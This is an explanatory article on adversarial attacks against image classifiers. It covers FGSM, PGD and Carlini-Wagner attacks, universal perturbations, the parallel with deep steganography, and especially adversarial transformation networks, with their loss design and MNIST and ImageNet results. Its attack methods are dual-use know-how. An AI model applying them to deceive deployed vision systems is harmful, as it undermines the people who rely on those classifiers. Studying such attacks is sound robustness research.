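# Generating adversarial inputs with a trained network: adversarial transformation networks and steganographic universal perturbations

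## Adversarial images, universal perturbations and hidden images

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, puts it in the wrong category. A person comparing the two versions would notice little or no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made each alteration by searching for the change that most increased the network's prediction error, and found that the same alteration could mislead a second network trained on different pictures.

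For some years afterwards, attackers mostly repeated that kind of search for every new picture. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) instead trained a neural network to alter the pictures, which they named an adversarial transformation network (ATN). Once trained, an ATN turns a new picture into an adversarial one in a single pass. Any trained network that outputs adversarial images, or changes to add to images, is called a generator.

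A related line of research grew out of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one. In *Hiding Images in Plain Sight*, also from 2017, Baluja trained networks to hide one full-colour photograph inside another. Researchers have since used the same techniques to study and build adversarial changes.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

A colour image x is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, ranging from 0 to 255 or, after rescaling, from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these numbers. A classifier f takes x, computes a raw score (logit) for each class, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the class with the highest probability as the label f(x). The target model is the classifier that an attacker wants to mislead. The perturbation is the difference x′ − x between the altered image x′ and the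 original.

Baluja and Fischer write the untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do, as

minimise L(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where L is some measure of distance between images. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a class t in advance, and the condition becomes f(x′) = t. This is the harder task. An attacker who can solve it can also solve the untargeted one, by trying every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out. The choice of t matters too, and they report separate results for a random class, the easiest class and the hardest.

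Many attacks turn the problem round. They fix the largest change allowed, the perturbation bound ε, and look for the most damaging image within it:

maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and J is the loss, a number that rises as the model's probability for y falls. A success rate for this kind of attack means little without the value of ε used.

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for a norm, which reduces a whole perturbation to one number. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Shifting every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 10 levels out of 255 gives an L-infinity norm of 10 and an L2 norm of about 3,880, while shifting a single value by 200 gives 200 for both. Neither norm closely matches human vision. A uniform brightening and a fine speckle can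 have the same norm and look quite different, and Carlini and Wagner say that no such metric perfectly captures what people perceive as similar. L-infinity bounds of 10/255 and 16/255 are common in work on photographs.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss changes with small changes to each pixel value. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither the weights nor these gradients. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sort black-box attacks by whether the attacker can see the model's scores, can see only its final label, or has no contact with the model. An attacker with no contact makes the adversarial image on a surrogate model, a different network that the attacker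 has access to, and relies on transfer, meaning that the image also misleads the target.

The two recurring success measures are the fooling ratio and the targeted success rate, and the first has competing definitions. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines the fooling ratio as the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same name for the share of adversarial images that the model labels incorrectly, which Wang and colleagues call the attack success rate. With no perturbation, a model that is right on 80% of clean images scores zero under the first definition and 20% under the second. The targeted success rate is the share of images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen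 class. Baluja and Fischer exclude images that the model had already placed in that class, since those need no change.

### Optimising each image separately

Per-input optimisation is the family of methods that compute a fresh perturbation for every image. The cheapest well-known member is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed:

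x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. The method keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by exactly ε in that direction. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε·m·n. This increase grows with the size of the image, even though ε stays fixed. With 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 10/255, the total moves by about 59. Random noise of the same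 size has almost no effect, because its contributions cancel on average. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to build up. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their method at ε = 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) raised the error rate of a simple linear-type classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. This bound would be very large for photographs, but they justified it on the grounds that the digits are nearly pure black and white.

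A gradient describes the loss only close to the point where one computes it, so a single long step can miss. The obvious repair is to take several short steps, recompute the gradient each time, and pull the image back whenever it strays outside the bound:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. Under an L-infinity bound, Π clips each value so that it lies within ε of the original. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from up to 100,000 random starting points around the same image to see whether some starts led to a much higher loss than others. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. On that basis they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would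 do much better than PGD. They used small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, and they allow that isolated worse cases could exist that gradient methods do not find.

In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, taking more steps made the attack succeed more often on the model it was computed on, but less often on another model. With ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, as the white-box model and a bound of 16/255, one step of the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller steps succeeded on 99.6%. When the same images were given to Inception-v3, another classifier, the success rates were 32.8% for the single step and 17.7% for the ten. Steps that follow one model's gradients closely seem to fit the images to that model's peculiarities.

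Neither of these methods looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Optimiser-based attacks do, and the attack of Carlini and Wagner is the usual reference point. The condition f(x′) = t gives an optimiser nothing to follow, because a label jumps from one class to another without warning. They therefore replaced it with a penalty that shrinks smoothly as the image approaches class t:

h(x′) = max( highest Z(x′)ᵢ among classes i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ )

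Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. The penalty is the lead that the strongest rival class holds over t, and it reaches zero when t draws level. A positive κ makes the optimiser continue until t leads by that margin, which gives a more confident mistake. The full problem, in the L2 version, is then

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · h(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The optimiser adjusts w rather than the pixels. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel values stay between 0 and 1 and need no clipping. The constant c sets the weight given to a successful attack relative to a small perturbation. If c is too low, the attack fails, and if it is too high, the perturbation is larger than necessary, so Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works. In their experiments, this took 20 rounds of binary search per image, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round.

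That effort showed that defensive distillation was less secure than it had seemed. This defence, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image. Their perturbations varied in size with the choice of penalty. The worst of seven candidates was the cross-entropy loss that earlier work had most often suggested, and it produced perturbations about three times as large as the best.

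### One perturbation for most images

All of the computation above starts again with the next picture. A universal perturbation avoids this. It is one fixed pattern v that misleads the model on most images to which an attacker adds it. Formally, for images x drawn at random from some distribution, v must satisfy

P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ δ and ‖v‖ ≤ ε

so δ is the fooling ratio that the attacker demands. (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced the idea, write the threshold as 1 − δ; the form here follows Akhtar and colleagues.) A targeted version replaces the first condition with f(x + v) = t.

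It was a surprise that any such v exists at a small ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built these patterns with an iterative procedure and tested them on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. With an L-infinity bound of 10 on the scale to 255, the fooling ratio ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six convolutional classifiers of the period. A pattern made for one of them, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five. The bound is about 4% of the norm of a typical image. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as often slightly perceptible, so these patterns are usually called "quasi-imperceptible".

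A universal perturbation has to outweigh the content of thousands of images that weren't used to make it, whereas an image-specific perturbation can exploit the particular features of one image. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) compared VGG-19's internal response to a perturbed image with its response to the perturbation alone. In the later layers, the two responses closely resembled each other for universal perturbations, with a cosine similarity of around 0.75 (1 would mean the same direction). For image-specific perturbations, the similarity stayed near zero.

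### Hiding one image inside another

In steganography, the cover image is the ordinary picture, the secret image is the one to hide, and the container image is the combined result that the sender passes on. Some recent papers call the container a stego image. A decoder recovers the secret from the container. Steganalysis is the statistical detection of hidden content, and it usually determines only whether a picture contains any.

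Older methods typically write a short message into the least significant bits of the pixel values, the last binary digits, which alter a colour by a barely visible amount. They usually carry less than half a bit per pixel. A full-colour secret image of the same size as its cover needs 24. Baluja reached that capacity by giving up exact recovery and training three networks together: one prepares the secret, one merges it with the cover, and one acts as the decoder. The training loss is

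‖c − c′‖ + β‖s − s′‖

where c is the cover, c′ the container, s the secret and s′ the recovered secret, and β sets how much the secret's quality counts. With β = 0.75 the container differed from its cover by an average of 2.8 levels out of 256 per colour value, and the recovered secret was off by 3.6. Simply overwriting the cover's four lowest bits with the secret's four highest gave errors of 5.4 and 4.0.

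These systems can hide a lot of data, but *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021) notes that steganalysis can detect most of them fairly easily. The survey also distinguishes cover-dependent hiding, where the network adapts its changes to each cover, from universal hiding, where the network encodes the secret without taking the cover as an input. The sender can then add the encoded pattern to any picture, much as an attacker adds a universal perturbation.

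Where the changes go in an image depends on frequency. Low-frequency content varies slowly across an image, like a clear sky or the broad shape of an object. High-frequency content changes from pixel to pixel, like edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform splits an image into these components. A low-pass filter keeps only the coarse part, and a high-pass filter keeps only the fine part. Natural photographs hold most of their energy at low and middle frequencies. Baluja observes that people find changes harder to spot in busy, high-frequency regions than in flat ones. Trained hiding networks mostly make use of this. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Secrets Are Showing*, subtracted covers from containers for 11 hiding models and found that most of them place their changes at middle and high frequencies.

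### Where hiding and attacking meet

Making an adversarial image and hiding one image in another both require a change that people miss and a network responds to. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this similarity in 2014, when they compared their linear argument to "accidental steganography", in which a model responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger.

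Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with hybrid images, which combine the coarse content of one photograph with the fine content of another. To a person, a hybrid looks like the photograph that supplied the coarse content. At one filter setting, VGG-19 classified 23.1% of images correctly from fine content alone and 16.1% from coarse content alone, so both carried usable information. On the hybrids, its label matched the fine-content image 16.0% of the time and the coarse-content image 0.9% of the time. This is good evidence that fine detail has more influence on the label when the two conflict, though it comes from a single network, and at narrower settings that network could barely recognise the coarse images even on their own. Zhang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that an effective perturbation must be high-frequency, but only for universal perturbations. Other researchers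 have made image-specific perturbations that work at low frequencies.

Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, draw the parallel differently, starting from digital watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify an image's owner. A watermark detector classifies images as marked or unmarked. Removing a mark means finding the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between these classes, which is the same minimisation problem as an adversarial attack. They therefore compare the attacker to someone who destroys a hidden signal, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare the attacker to someone who plants one.

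Hiding an image and attacking a classifier differ most in what the receiving network has learned. A decoder trains alongside the encoder, so training can produce any code that works for both. An attacker usually targets a classifier that is already trained and has to find changes to which it already responds. The attacker also needs no decoder, because the image only has to cause a wrong label. The loss that trains a hiding network contains no term for any classifier's label, so researchers have had to test whether container images also mislead classifiers.

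## Training a network to turn any image into an adversarial one

Baluja and Fischer define an adversarial transformation network (ATN) as a function g that turns an image x into an altered image x′ = g(x) of the same size. They focus on targeted, white-box attacks on a model f. Each ATN is trained for a single target class t, so covering the ten digits of MNIST takes ten ATNs.

### One training step

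Take an ATN whose purpose is to make a digit classifier answer "7". A training step on a picture of a 3 goes like this:

1. The target model classifies the original picture and returns a list y of ten probabilities, one for each digit.
2. The training program makes an edited copy of this list, r(y, t), in which 7 has the highest probability. The altered picture should produce this output.
3. The ATN transforms the picture into x′.
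4. The target model classifies x′.
5. The program computes a loss from two differences: between x′ and the original picture, and between the model's new output f(x′) and the edited list r(y, t).
6. The program changes the ATN's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and leaves the target model's weights as they were.

The last step relies on backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each weight in a network affects the loss. The ATN's weights θ influence the target model's output only through the picture, so the gradient of the output loss L is a product of three factors:

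∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂f(x′) · ∂f(x′)/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂θ

To compute the middle factor, we go backwards through the target model, from its output to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method makes a similar backward pass, then changes the pixels directly. In ATN training, the last factor converts the pixel gradient into a change in the ATN's weights, which affects every image it processes afterwards. Baluja and Fischer call the target model frozen because its weights stay fixed, but training still uses its gradients at every step.

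Once training ends, the attacker no longer needs the target model. Running the ATN on a new image takes less computation than even the fast gradient sign method, as long as the ATN is not much larger than the target model.

### What each part of the loss prevents

The full training problem is

minimise over θ: Σᵢ [ β · L_X( g(xᵢ), xᵢ ) + L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), f(xᵢ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the training images. L_X is the image loss, which grows as the altered image moves away from the original. L_Y is the output loss, the L2 distance between f(g(x)) and the edited list r(f(x), t). The number β sets how much the image loss counts.

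If Baluja and Fischer had used only the output loss, the ATN could have drawn a perfect 7 over every input, which both the classifier and any person would label "7". With only the image loss, the ATN would learn to copy its input, because an exact copy has zero loss. An ideal image loss would closely match human perception, but Baluja and Fischer judged plain L2 distance sufficient.

β does a similar job to the constant c in Carlini and Wagner's attack, except that it multiplies the distance and c multiplies the attack term. Carlini and Wagner could afford to search for a suitable c for every image. An ATN has one β for all images, fixed before training, so a stubborn image gets no extra allowance and an easy one may change more than it needs to. β is also not a perturbation bound. It makes large changes costly during training, but it doesn't cap the change to any particular image or pixel,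 and so a success rate at β = 0.005 isn't directly comparable with a success rate at ε = 10/255.

Neither loss term uses the correct label. The output loss compares the classifier's output on the altered image with an edited version of its output on the original, so the ATN can be trained on any collection of unlabelled images. Baluja and Fischer describe this as self-supervised training. Because the ATN learns from the classifier's outputs, it also inherits the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier already misclassifies a badly written 3 as an 8, the edited output ranks 8, not 3, just below the target class.

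### The precedent in style transfer

Baluja and Fischer compare their method to fast style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a given artwork. The first neural method for style transfer, by Gatys and colleagues in 2015, adjusted each picture's pixels by repeated gradient steps until its activation statistics in a fixed classification network matched those of the artwork. This took several seconds for a small picture on a high-end graphics processor. In *Texture Networks*, Ulyanov, Lebedev and colleagues (2016) trained a generator to do this in one pass, hundreds of times faster.

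Baluja and Fischer's method has nearly the same parts as that of Ulyanov and colleagues, who also froze a pretrained network, passed the error back through it and updated only the generator. Ulyanov and colleagues' loss also had two terms, one for matching the artwork's texture and one for preserving the photograph's content, with a weight to balance them. They trained one generator per style, much as Baluja and Fischer trained one per target class. Machine-learning researchers use the term amortisation for doing a large amount of computation once, in training, so that each later input takes little computation to produce.

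*Improved Texture Networks* (2017) reports that early one-pass stylisation, though faster than the iterative method, gave worse results both visually and by measurement, and describes changes that made the results comparable. A similar shortfall would be unsurprising in an ATN, because one set of weights has to work for every input, whereas an iterative search treats each input separately.

### Reranking the model's output

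The most distinctive part of the ATN is r, the function that edits the model's output, which Baluja and Fischer call a reranking function. It replaces the target class's probability with α times the current maximum, where α is greater than 1, and then divides every probability by the new total so that they sum to one again.

Suppose a model with four classes returns (0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02), the target class is the fourth and α = 1.5. The fourth entry becomes 1.5 × 0.70 = 1.05. The entries now sum to 2.03, and dividing each by this sum gives about (0.345, 0.099, 0.039, 0.517). The simplest alternative is a one-hot target, which gives the chosen class a probability of 1 and all others 0.

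| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output on the original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Reranked target, α = 1.5 | 0.345 | 0.099 | 0.039 | 0.517 |
| One-hot target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the reranked list, the first three classes keep their order and proportions, so class 1 is still 3.5 times as probable as class 2. The attacker's class is α times as probable as the runner-up. When a model assigns nearly all of its probability to one class, as digit classifiers often do, α = 1.5 sets a target of only about 60% for the attacker's class and 40% for the original one.

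Baluja and Fischer chose this form to reduce distortion. In the example, the model's output must move about 0.62 in L2 distance to reach the reranked list and about 1.22 to reach the one-hot list. A smaller change in the output should need a smaller change to the image, but this isn't guaranteed, because a deep network can respond strongly to one small change and hardly at all to another. They did not train a one-hot version for comparison, so their results don't show how much reranking reduces distortion.

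*Learning to Attack* (Baluja and Fischer, 2018), the conference version of the work, adds a second motive for the ATN, which is to control what kind of mistake the target model makes. An attacker can specify the model's whole output ranking, and could in principle write a different r to produce another ranking.

Reranking needs the full list of probabilities, but some systems return only a label. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, faced this problem when they applied the ATN objective to sequences of measurements, such as sensor readings. One of their target models gives each new sequence the label of the nearest stored example, and has neither probabilities nor gradients. A one-hot target would have worked with labels alone, but they objected that it discards the class order and removes α as a way to limit distortion. They therefore trained a "student"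 network to imitate the target model's answers, then trained the ATN against the student. They found that their target models were vulnerable on all 42 datasets they tried.

### Success rates on handwritten digits

Baluja and Fischer's main test used MNIST, whose images are 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey. The target model was a small network that classified 98.6% of test digits correctly. They tried three ATN designs that each redraw the whole image. The first uses only fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before. The second has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a fully connected layer. The third has three convolutional layers followed by layers that enlarge the result back to full size. They trained a separate ATN for each combination of design, target digit (ten) and β (three values), making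 90 in total, all with α = 1.5.

The table shows the targeted success rate, averaged over the ten target digits. The figure in brackets is the share of those successes in which the model's original answer ranked second.

| ATN design | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.1% (91.7%) | 84.1% (93.4%) | 95.9% (95.3%) |
| Convolutional, then fully connected | 61.8% (93.8%) | 77.7% (95.8%) | 89.2% (97.4%) |
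| Convolutional, then enlarging | 66.6% (95.5%) | 82.5% (96.6%) | 91.4% (97.5%) |

Lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points or more in every design, but it also made the digits visibly less faithful to the originals. With β = 0.010, Baluja and Fischer found no successful transformation of a 0 into a "1". The two digits have few strokes in common, and the heavy penalty on distortion seems to have ruled out the necessary change.

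Most of the altered digits kept their shape. The large empty areas stayed empty, without the scattered black and white specks that some earlier attacks produced. Typically, a patch of a light stroke became darker. Vertical strokes often grew stronger, particularly when the ATN's target was "1". Baluja and Fischer found it harder to see a consistent pattern for other targets, such as "8".

"Adversarial Transformation Networks" shows the loss of fidelity in pictures but gives no average distance, so the three designs are hard to rank. The fully connected ATN has the highest success rate at every β, but it also least often keeps the classifier's original answer in second place. Its higher success rate may come from a better attack or simply from larger changes to the digits.

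### Keeping the original answer in second place

The bracketed figures are percentages of the successful attacks alone. The original paper's caption is easy to misread because it describes them as the share of times that the model chose the target and kept the original answer second. For the fully connected ATN at β = 0.010, that would mean both happened on 91.7% of images even though the model chose the target on only 69.1%, which is impossible. Both happened on about 0.691 × 0.917 = 63.4% of images. The paper's separate figure for all images is 63.5%, which can be slightly higher than the product because it also counts failed attacks in which a third digit came first and the original answer second.

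Lower places were less stable. Among successful attacks, the other leading classes moved by an average of 0.79 to 1.04 places, depending on the design and β. This is probably because the output loss is an L2 distance. When a model is confident, the classes from third place down may all have probabilities below 0.01, and swapping two such small numbers barely changes the loss. The loss therefore strongly penalizes the ATN for failing to put the original answer second, but hardly penalizes it for changing the order of the classes below.

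It is unclear how much of the second-place score comes from reranking, because any attack that makes small enough changes tends to leave the original class near the top. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, measured this for per-input attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. A long run of Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose loss has no term for preserving the order of classes, succeeded on every image. The correct class still ranked in the top five for 87.0% of them, with an average rank of 2.6. Ten steps of projected gradient descent, which made much larger changes and did not aim for any particular class, pushed the correct class down to an average rank of about 307.

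Zhang and Wu also consider this closeness a weakness. If a system passes a classifier's top five answers to a later stage, the right answer would still be among them, so an attack with a 100% success rate might not affect the final decision. They therefore designed target distributions that push the correct class further down. Baluja and Fischer wanted it to stay in second place because they cared most about keeping distortion low. Which approach an attacker would prefer depends on how the rest of the system uses the ranking.

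### Giving the ATN the model's hidden activations

An ATN normally receives only the image. Baluja and Fischer also tried giving it the target model's hidden activations, the intermediate values the model computes from the image. They used only the activations of the last fully connected layer before the output, because convolutional layers have too many to be practical.

The success rate did not improve consistently. It rose in five of the nine combinations of design and β, with a largest gain from 61.8% to 68.1%, and fell in the other four, in one case from 84.1% to 81.4%. The second-place score, measured among successes, improved in all nine, by 1.5 to 3.1 points. For the fully connected ATN at β = 0.001, it rose from 95.3% to 98.1%. Baluja and Fischer speculate that the activations contain hints about the original classification that help the ATN preserve it. The improvement in the second-place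 score is small, but it is too consistent to be likely due to chance. However, the attacker now has to run the target model on every new image to obtain the activations, whereas an ordinary ATN does not need the target model after training.

Karim and colleagues gave their generator a different kind of extra information, the gradient of the target class's probability with respect to the input. They argue that this helps the generator make effective changes with less distortion. They also had to compute this gradient for every input, although in their black-box attacks they used the student network to do so, not the system under attack.

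### Ten ATNs in parallel and in series

Baluja and Fischer tested whether the same images were vulnerable to every ATN. They passed each of 1,000 test images separately through ten ATNs of the third design, one for each digit, with β = 0.005. All ten succeeded on 283 of the images.

That is more than we would expect from the average success rate. One of the ten targets is normally the digit already in the picture, which leaves nine real changes. If each had an independent 82.5% chance of success, all nine would work on about 177 images in 1,000. The excess suggests that some images are easy to push towards any class, while others are hard to push towards several. If so, the average rate is only a rough guide for an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer on a particular image.

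The second test applied the ATNs in sequence. The one for 0 altered the original image, the one for 1 altered the result, and so on up to 9. All ten succeeded in turn on 741 of the 1,000 images. By the ninth alteration, most of the images were badly degraded and usually unrecognisable, so the higher figure doesn't indicate a better attack. Each ATN weakened the strokes that supported the current answer and added only a few pixels, so the digit faded and the classifier's answer became easier to change.

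The image loss could not prevent this, because it penalises the distance between an ATN's output and its own input, and from the second ATN onwards that input is already altered. Ten small changes can therefore take the image far from the original even if the loss for each one is small.

Chaining the ATNs also failed to preserve the order of classes. If the order were preserved perfectly, an 8 that passed through the first two ATNs would produce the ranking 1, 0, 8. But the ATNs had trained only on unaltered digits, and the second often destroyed the faint changes that had made the first one work. Baluja and Fischer suggest training ATNs on images that other ATNs have already modified, but they did not try it.

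### Later changes to the training objective

Training one ATN per target class is manageable for ten digits, but Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Once a MAN* that covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes this way would take 120 million training iterations. They instead trained a single generator that takes the target class as a second input, using random targets for 280,000 iterations. On ImageNet images with randomly chosen targets, it reached a targeted success rate of about 99% against VGG-16, a convolutional classifier.

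They kept the two-part loss and the frozen target model but dropped the reranking. For the output loss they used ordinary cross-entropy, which trains the generator to push the target class's probability towards 1, much like a one-hot target. This loss worked well in all their experiments.

Han and colleagues also retrained ATNs for comparison, one target class at a time, and rescaled every method's perturbations to the same L2 norm, equivalent to changing every colour value by 10 levels. Against VGG-16, the ATN succeeded on 88.2% of ImageNet images, while the single-target versions of their own generator and another early generator, generative adversarial perturbations (GAP), all reached about 99.9%. Against ResNet-152, the ATN succeeded on 82.0%, and the others on at least 99.6%. GAP and the ATN both had 7.84 million parameters, so the gap between them can't be due to size and is more likely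 due to the objective. An ATN is trained to rank the target class narrowly first with little distortion, but keeping distortion low is no advantage when every perturbation is rescaled to the same norm. The result shows that the ATN is the weaker attack at a fixed norm, but not whether reranking keeps changes smaller when the attacker is free to choose their size.

In more recent comparisons, Wang and colleagues also report that the effectiveness of generator-based attacks against other models varies with the loss used to train the generator.

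Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, changed the ATN's recipe in two further ways for attacks on time series. They replaced the cost on distortion with a hard limit, by computing the perturbation as

δ = ε · tanh( G(x) )

where G is the generator. The tanh keeps every change within ε. They also trained on true labels. Their tasks have only two classes, so the generator minimises the classification loss for the opposite of the correct label, and there is no order among the remaining classes to preserve.

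The one-pass version achieved a higher fooling ratio than an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method in three of nine combinations of dataset and target model, and a lower one in the other six. The gaps ranged from slight to large. On a household power consumption dataset, the generator changed 45.6% of a convolutional model's answers, while the iterative attack changed 88.7%.

Baronov and colleagues also tested training the generator without backpropagating through the target model. They ran the iterative attack once on every training example, stored the perturbations, and trained a generator to reproduce them. On the largest dataset, with 613 training examples, the best of these generators nearly matched the attack it imitated. On the two smaller datasets, with 50 and 180 examples, the shortage of training data limited the results. An ATN-style loss doesn't require stored perturbations,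 because the frozen target model provides an error signal for any image the generator produces.

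## Redrawing the image or adding a perturbation

Baluja and Fischer's ATNs for handwritten digits redraw the whole image. For photographs, the researchers also tried ATNs that compute only a change to add to the input. Both kinds train on the same two-part loss, but their errors occur in different places. The second kind tended to produce nearly the same change for every photograph.

### Two forms of output

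An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, usually after passing it through smaller layers. Baluja and Fischer call the redrawing form adversarial autoencoding because the network has the same task, but the reproduction must also get the attacker's label. The network generates every pixel of the output, so an autoencoding ATN has to learn to draw photographs, and any drawing errors count as changes to the image.

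A perturbation ATN computes

g(x) = tanh( x + G(x) )

where G is the trained part and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The addition carries the input straight to the output, as in residual networks, where each block adds a correction to its own input. If G starts with small weights, G(x) is close to zero and the ATN begins as an approximate copier. Training only has to find a change that moves the classifier.

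The tanh keeps every output value in the valid range but doesn't limit the perturbation, so G can still turn a black pixel white. In the formula that Baronov and colleagues later used for time series, the tanh encloses only the perturbation and so limits it. Taken literally, Baluja and Fischer's formula also reduces contrast. With G(x) = 0, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.46, and pure white drops from 1 to 0.76, which is about 30 levels darker on a 0–255 scale. G can correct this only if its output depends on the input.

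Both forms remain in use. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines a generator as a network that outputs either the adversarial image or the perturbation. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, considered both and chose to output the perturbation because that gave them better control over its size.

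### The ImageNet experiment

Baluja and Fischer compared the two forms on Inception ResNet v2, an ImageNet classifier that they describe in their 2018 abstract as deployed by Google. It mislabelled 19.9% of the validation photographs. Its input is a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values.

They designed four networks for the attack:

- Base-Deconv begins with the first few layers of the target model, including their trained weights, and then enlarges the result with deconvolutional layers, which work like convolutional layers in reverse.
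- Resize-Conv shrinks and enlarges the image by ordinary interpolation, with convolutional layers in between.
- Conv-Deconv is a larger stack of convolutional layers followed by deconvolutional ones.
- Conv-FC ends in two very large fully connected layers, with a separate output for each of the 268,203 values.

Conv-FC learned too slowly to redraw images, so it was used only to compute perturbations. Only Base-Deconv was trained to do both. This gave five combinations of network and output type, each trained for four target classes, for a total of 20 ATNs.

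Each ATN trained for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 images, for a total of 128,000 images, about a tenth of the ImageNet training set. All 20 ATNs used the same settings, with α = 1.5 and β = 0.01, which Baluja and Fischer had chosen in trial runs of 1,600 steps with "volcano" as the only target class. They tested every trained ATN on 1,000 validation images, and the table shows the targeted success rates.

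| Form | Network | Parameters | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoding | Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Autoencoding | Resize-Conv | 3.8 million | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Autoencoding | Conv-Deconv | 12.8 million | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |
| Perturbation | Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
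| Perturbation | Conv-FC | 233.7 million | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |

Baluja and Fischer conclude that autoencoding is better, with higher success rates and more reliable training. The two Base-Deconv rows support this best, since they differ only in the form of the output. Redrawing the image raised the success rate by 17 points for binoculars, 36 for the soccer ball and 45 for the zebra. The rest of the table is less clear. Leaving out volcano, the Conv-FC perturbation ATN beat two of the three autoencoding networks on every class, but it is also many times larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of output form from that of network size.

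The failure on volcano is odd, because the settings had been tuned on that class. Baluja and Fischer do not explain it, but these ATNs may have got stuck near their starting point. A perturbation ATN begins by nearly copying the photograph, and on most photographs the classifier gives "volcano" a probability close to zero. The output loss compares probabilities, and the derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is also close to zero, so the ATN would receive almost no signal about how to make the picture more volcano-like. An autoencoding ATN starts with unrecognisable drawings, on which the classifier may be less certain. The cross-entropy loss that Han and colleagues later used avoids the problem, because its gradient stays large when the target class has a low probability.

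This explanation is only a guess, and it doesn't account for the other three classes, where the same networks did learn. Baluja and Fischer trained each of the 20 ATNs once, so the failures could also be partly bad luck.

### Lost detail in redrawn images

All three autoencoding networks removed fine detail from the photographs. Their layers shrink the image before enlarging it, which discards the exact position of edges. A sharp edge in the wrong place adds more to the image loss than a blur that is moderately wrong everywhere, so the networks learn to blur edges.

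Base-Deconv and Conv-Deconv also tended to leave a checkerboard pattern. This is a common fault of deconvolutional layers, whose filters can overlap unevenly and give some output pixels more contributions than their neighbours. Baluja and Fischer built Resize-Conv to avoid the pattern, and it did, but its images came out very smooth.

New fine patterns, which carried the adversarial signal, replaced much of the lost detail. In a picture of a dog against the sky, many of the networks barely changed the sky but substantially changed the area around the edges of the dog's face. One network got a dog classified as a "volcano" by adding a few orange dots to its face. Another got a space shuttle classified as a "zebra" by darkening the lines on the tarmac, which then looked slightly like stripes, although no person would see a zebra in the picture.

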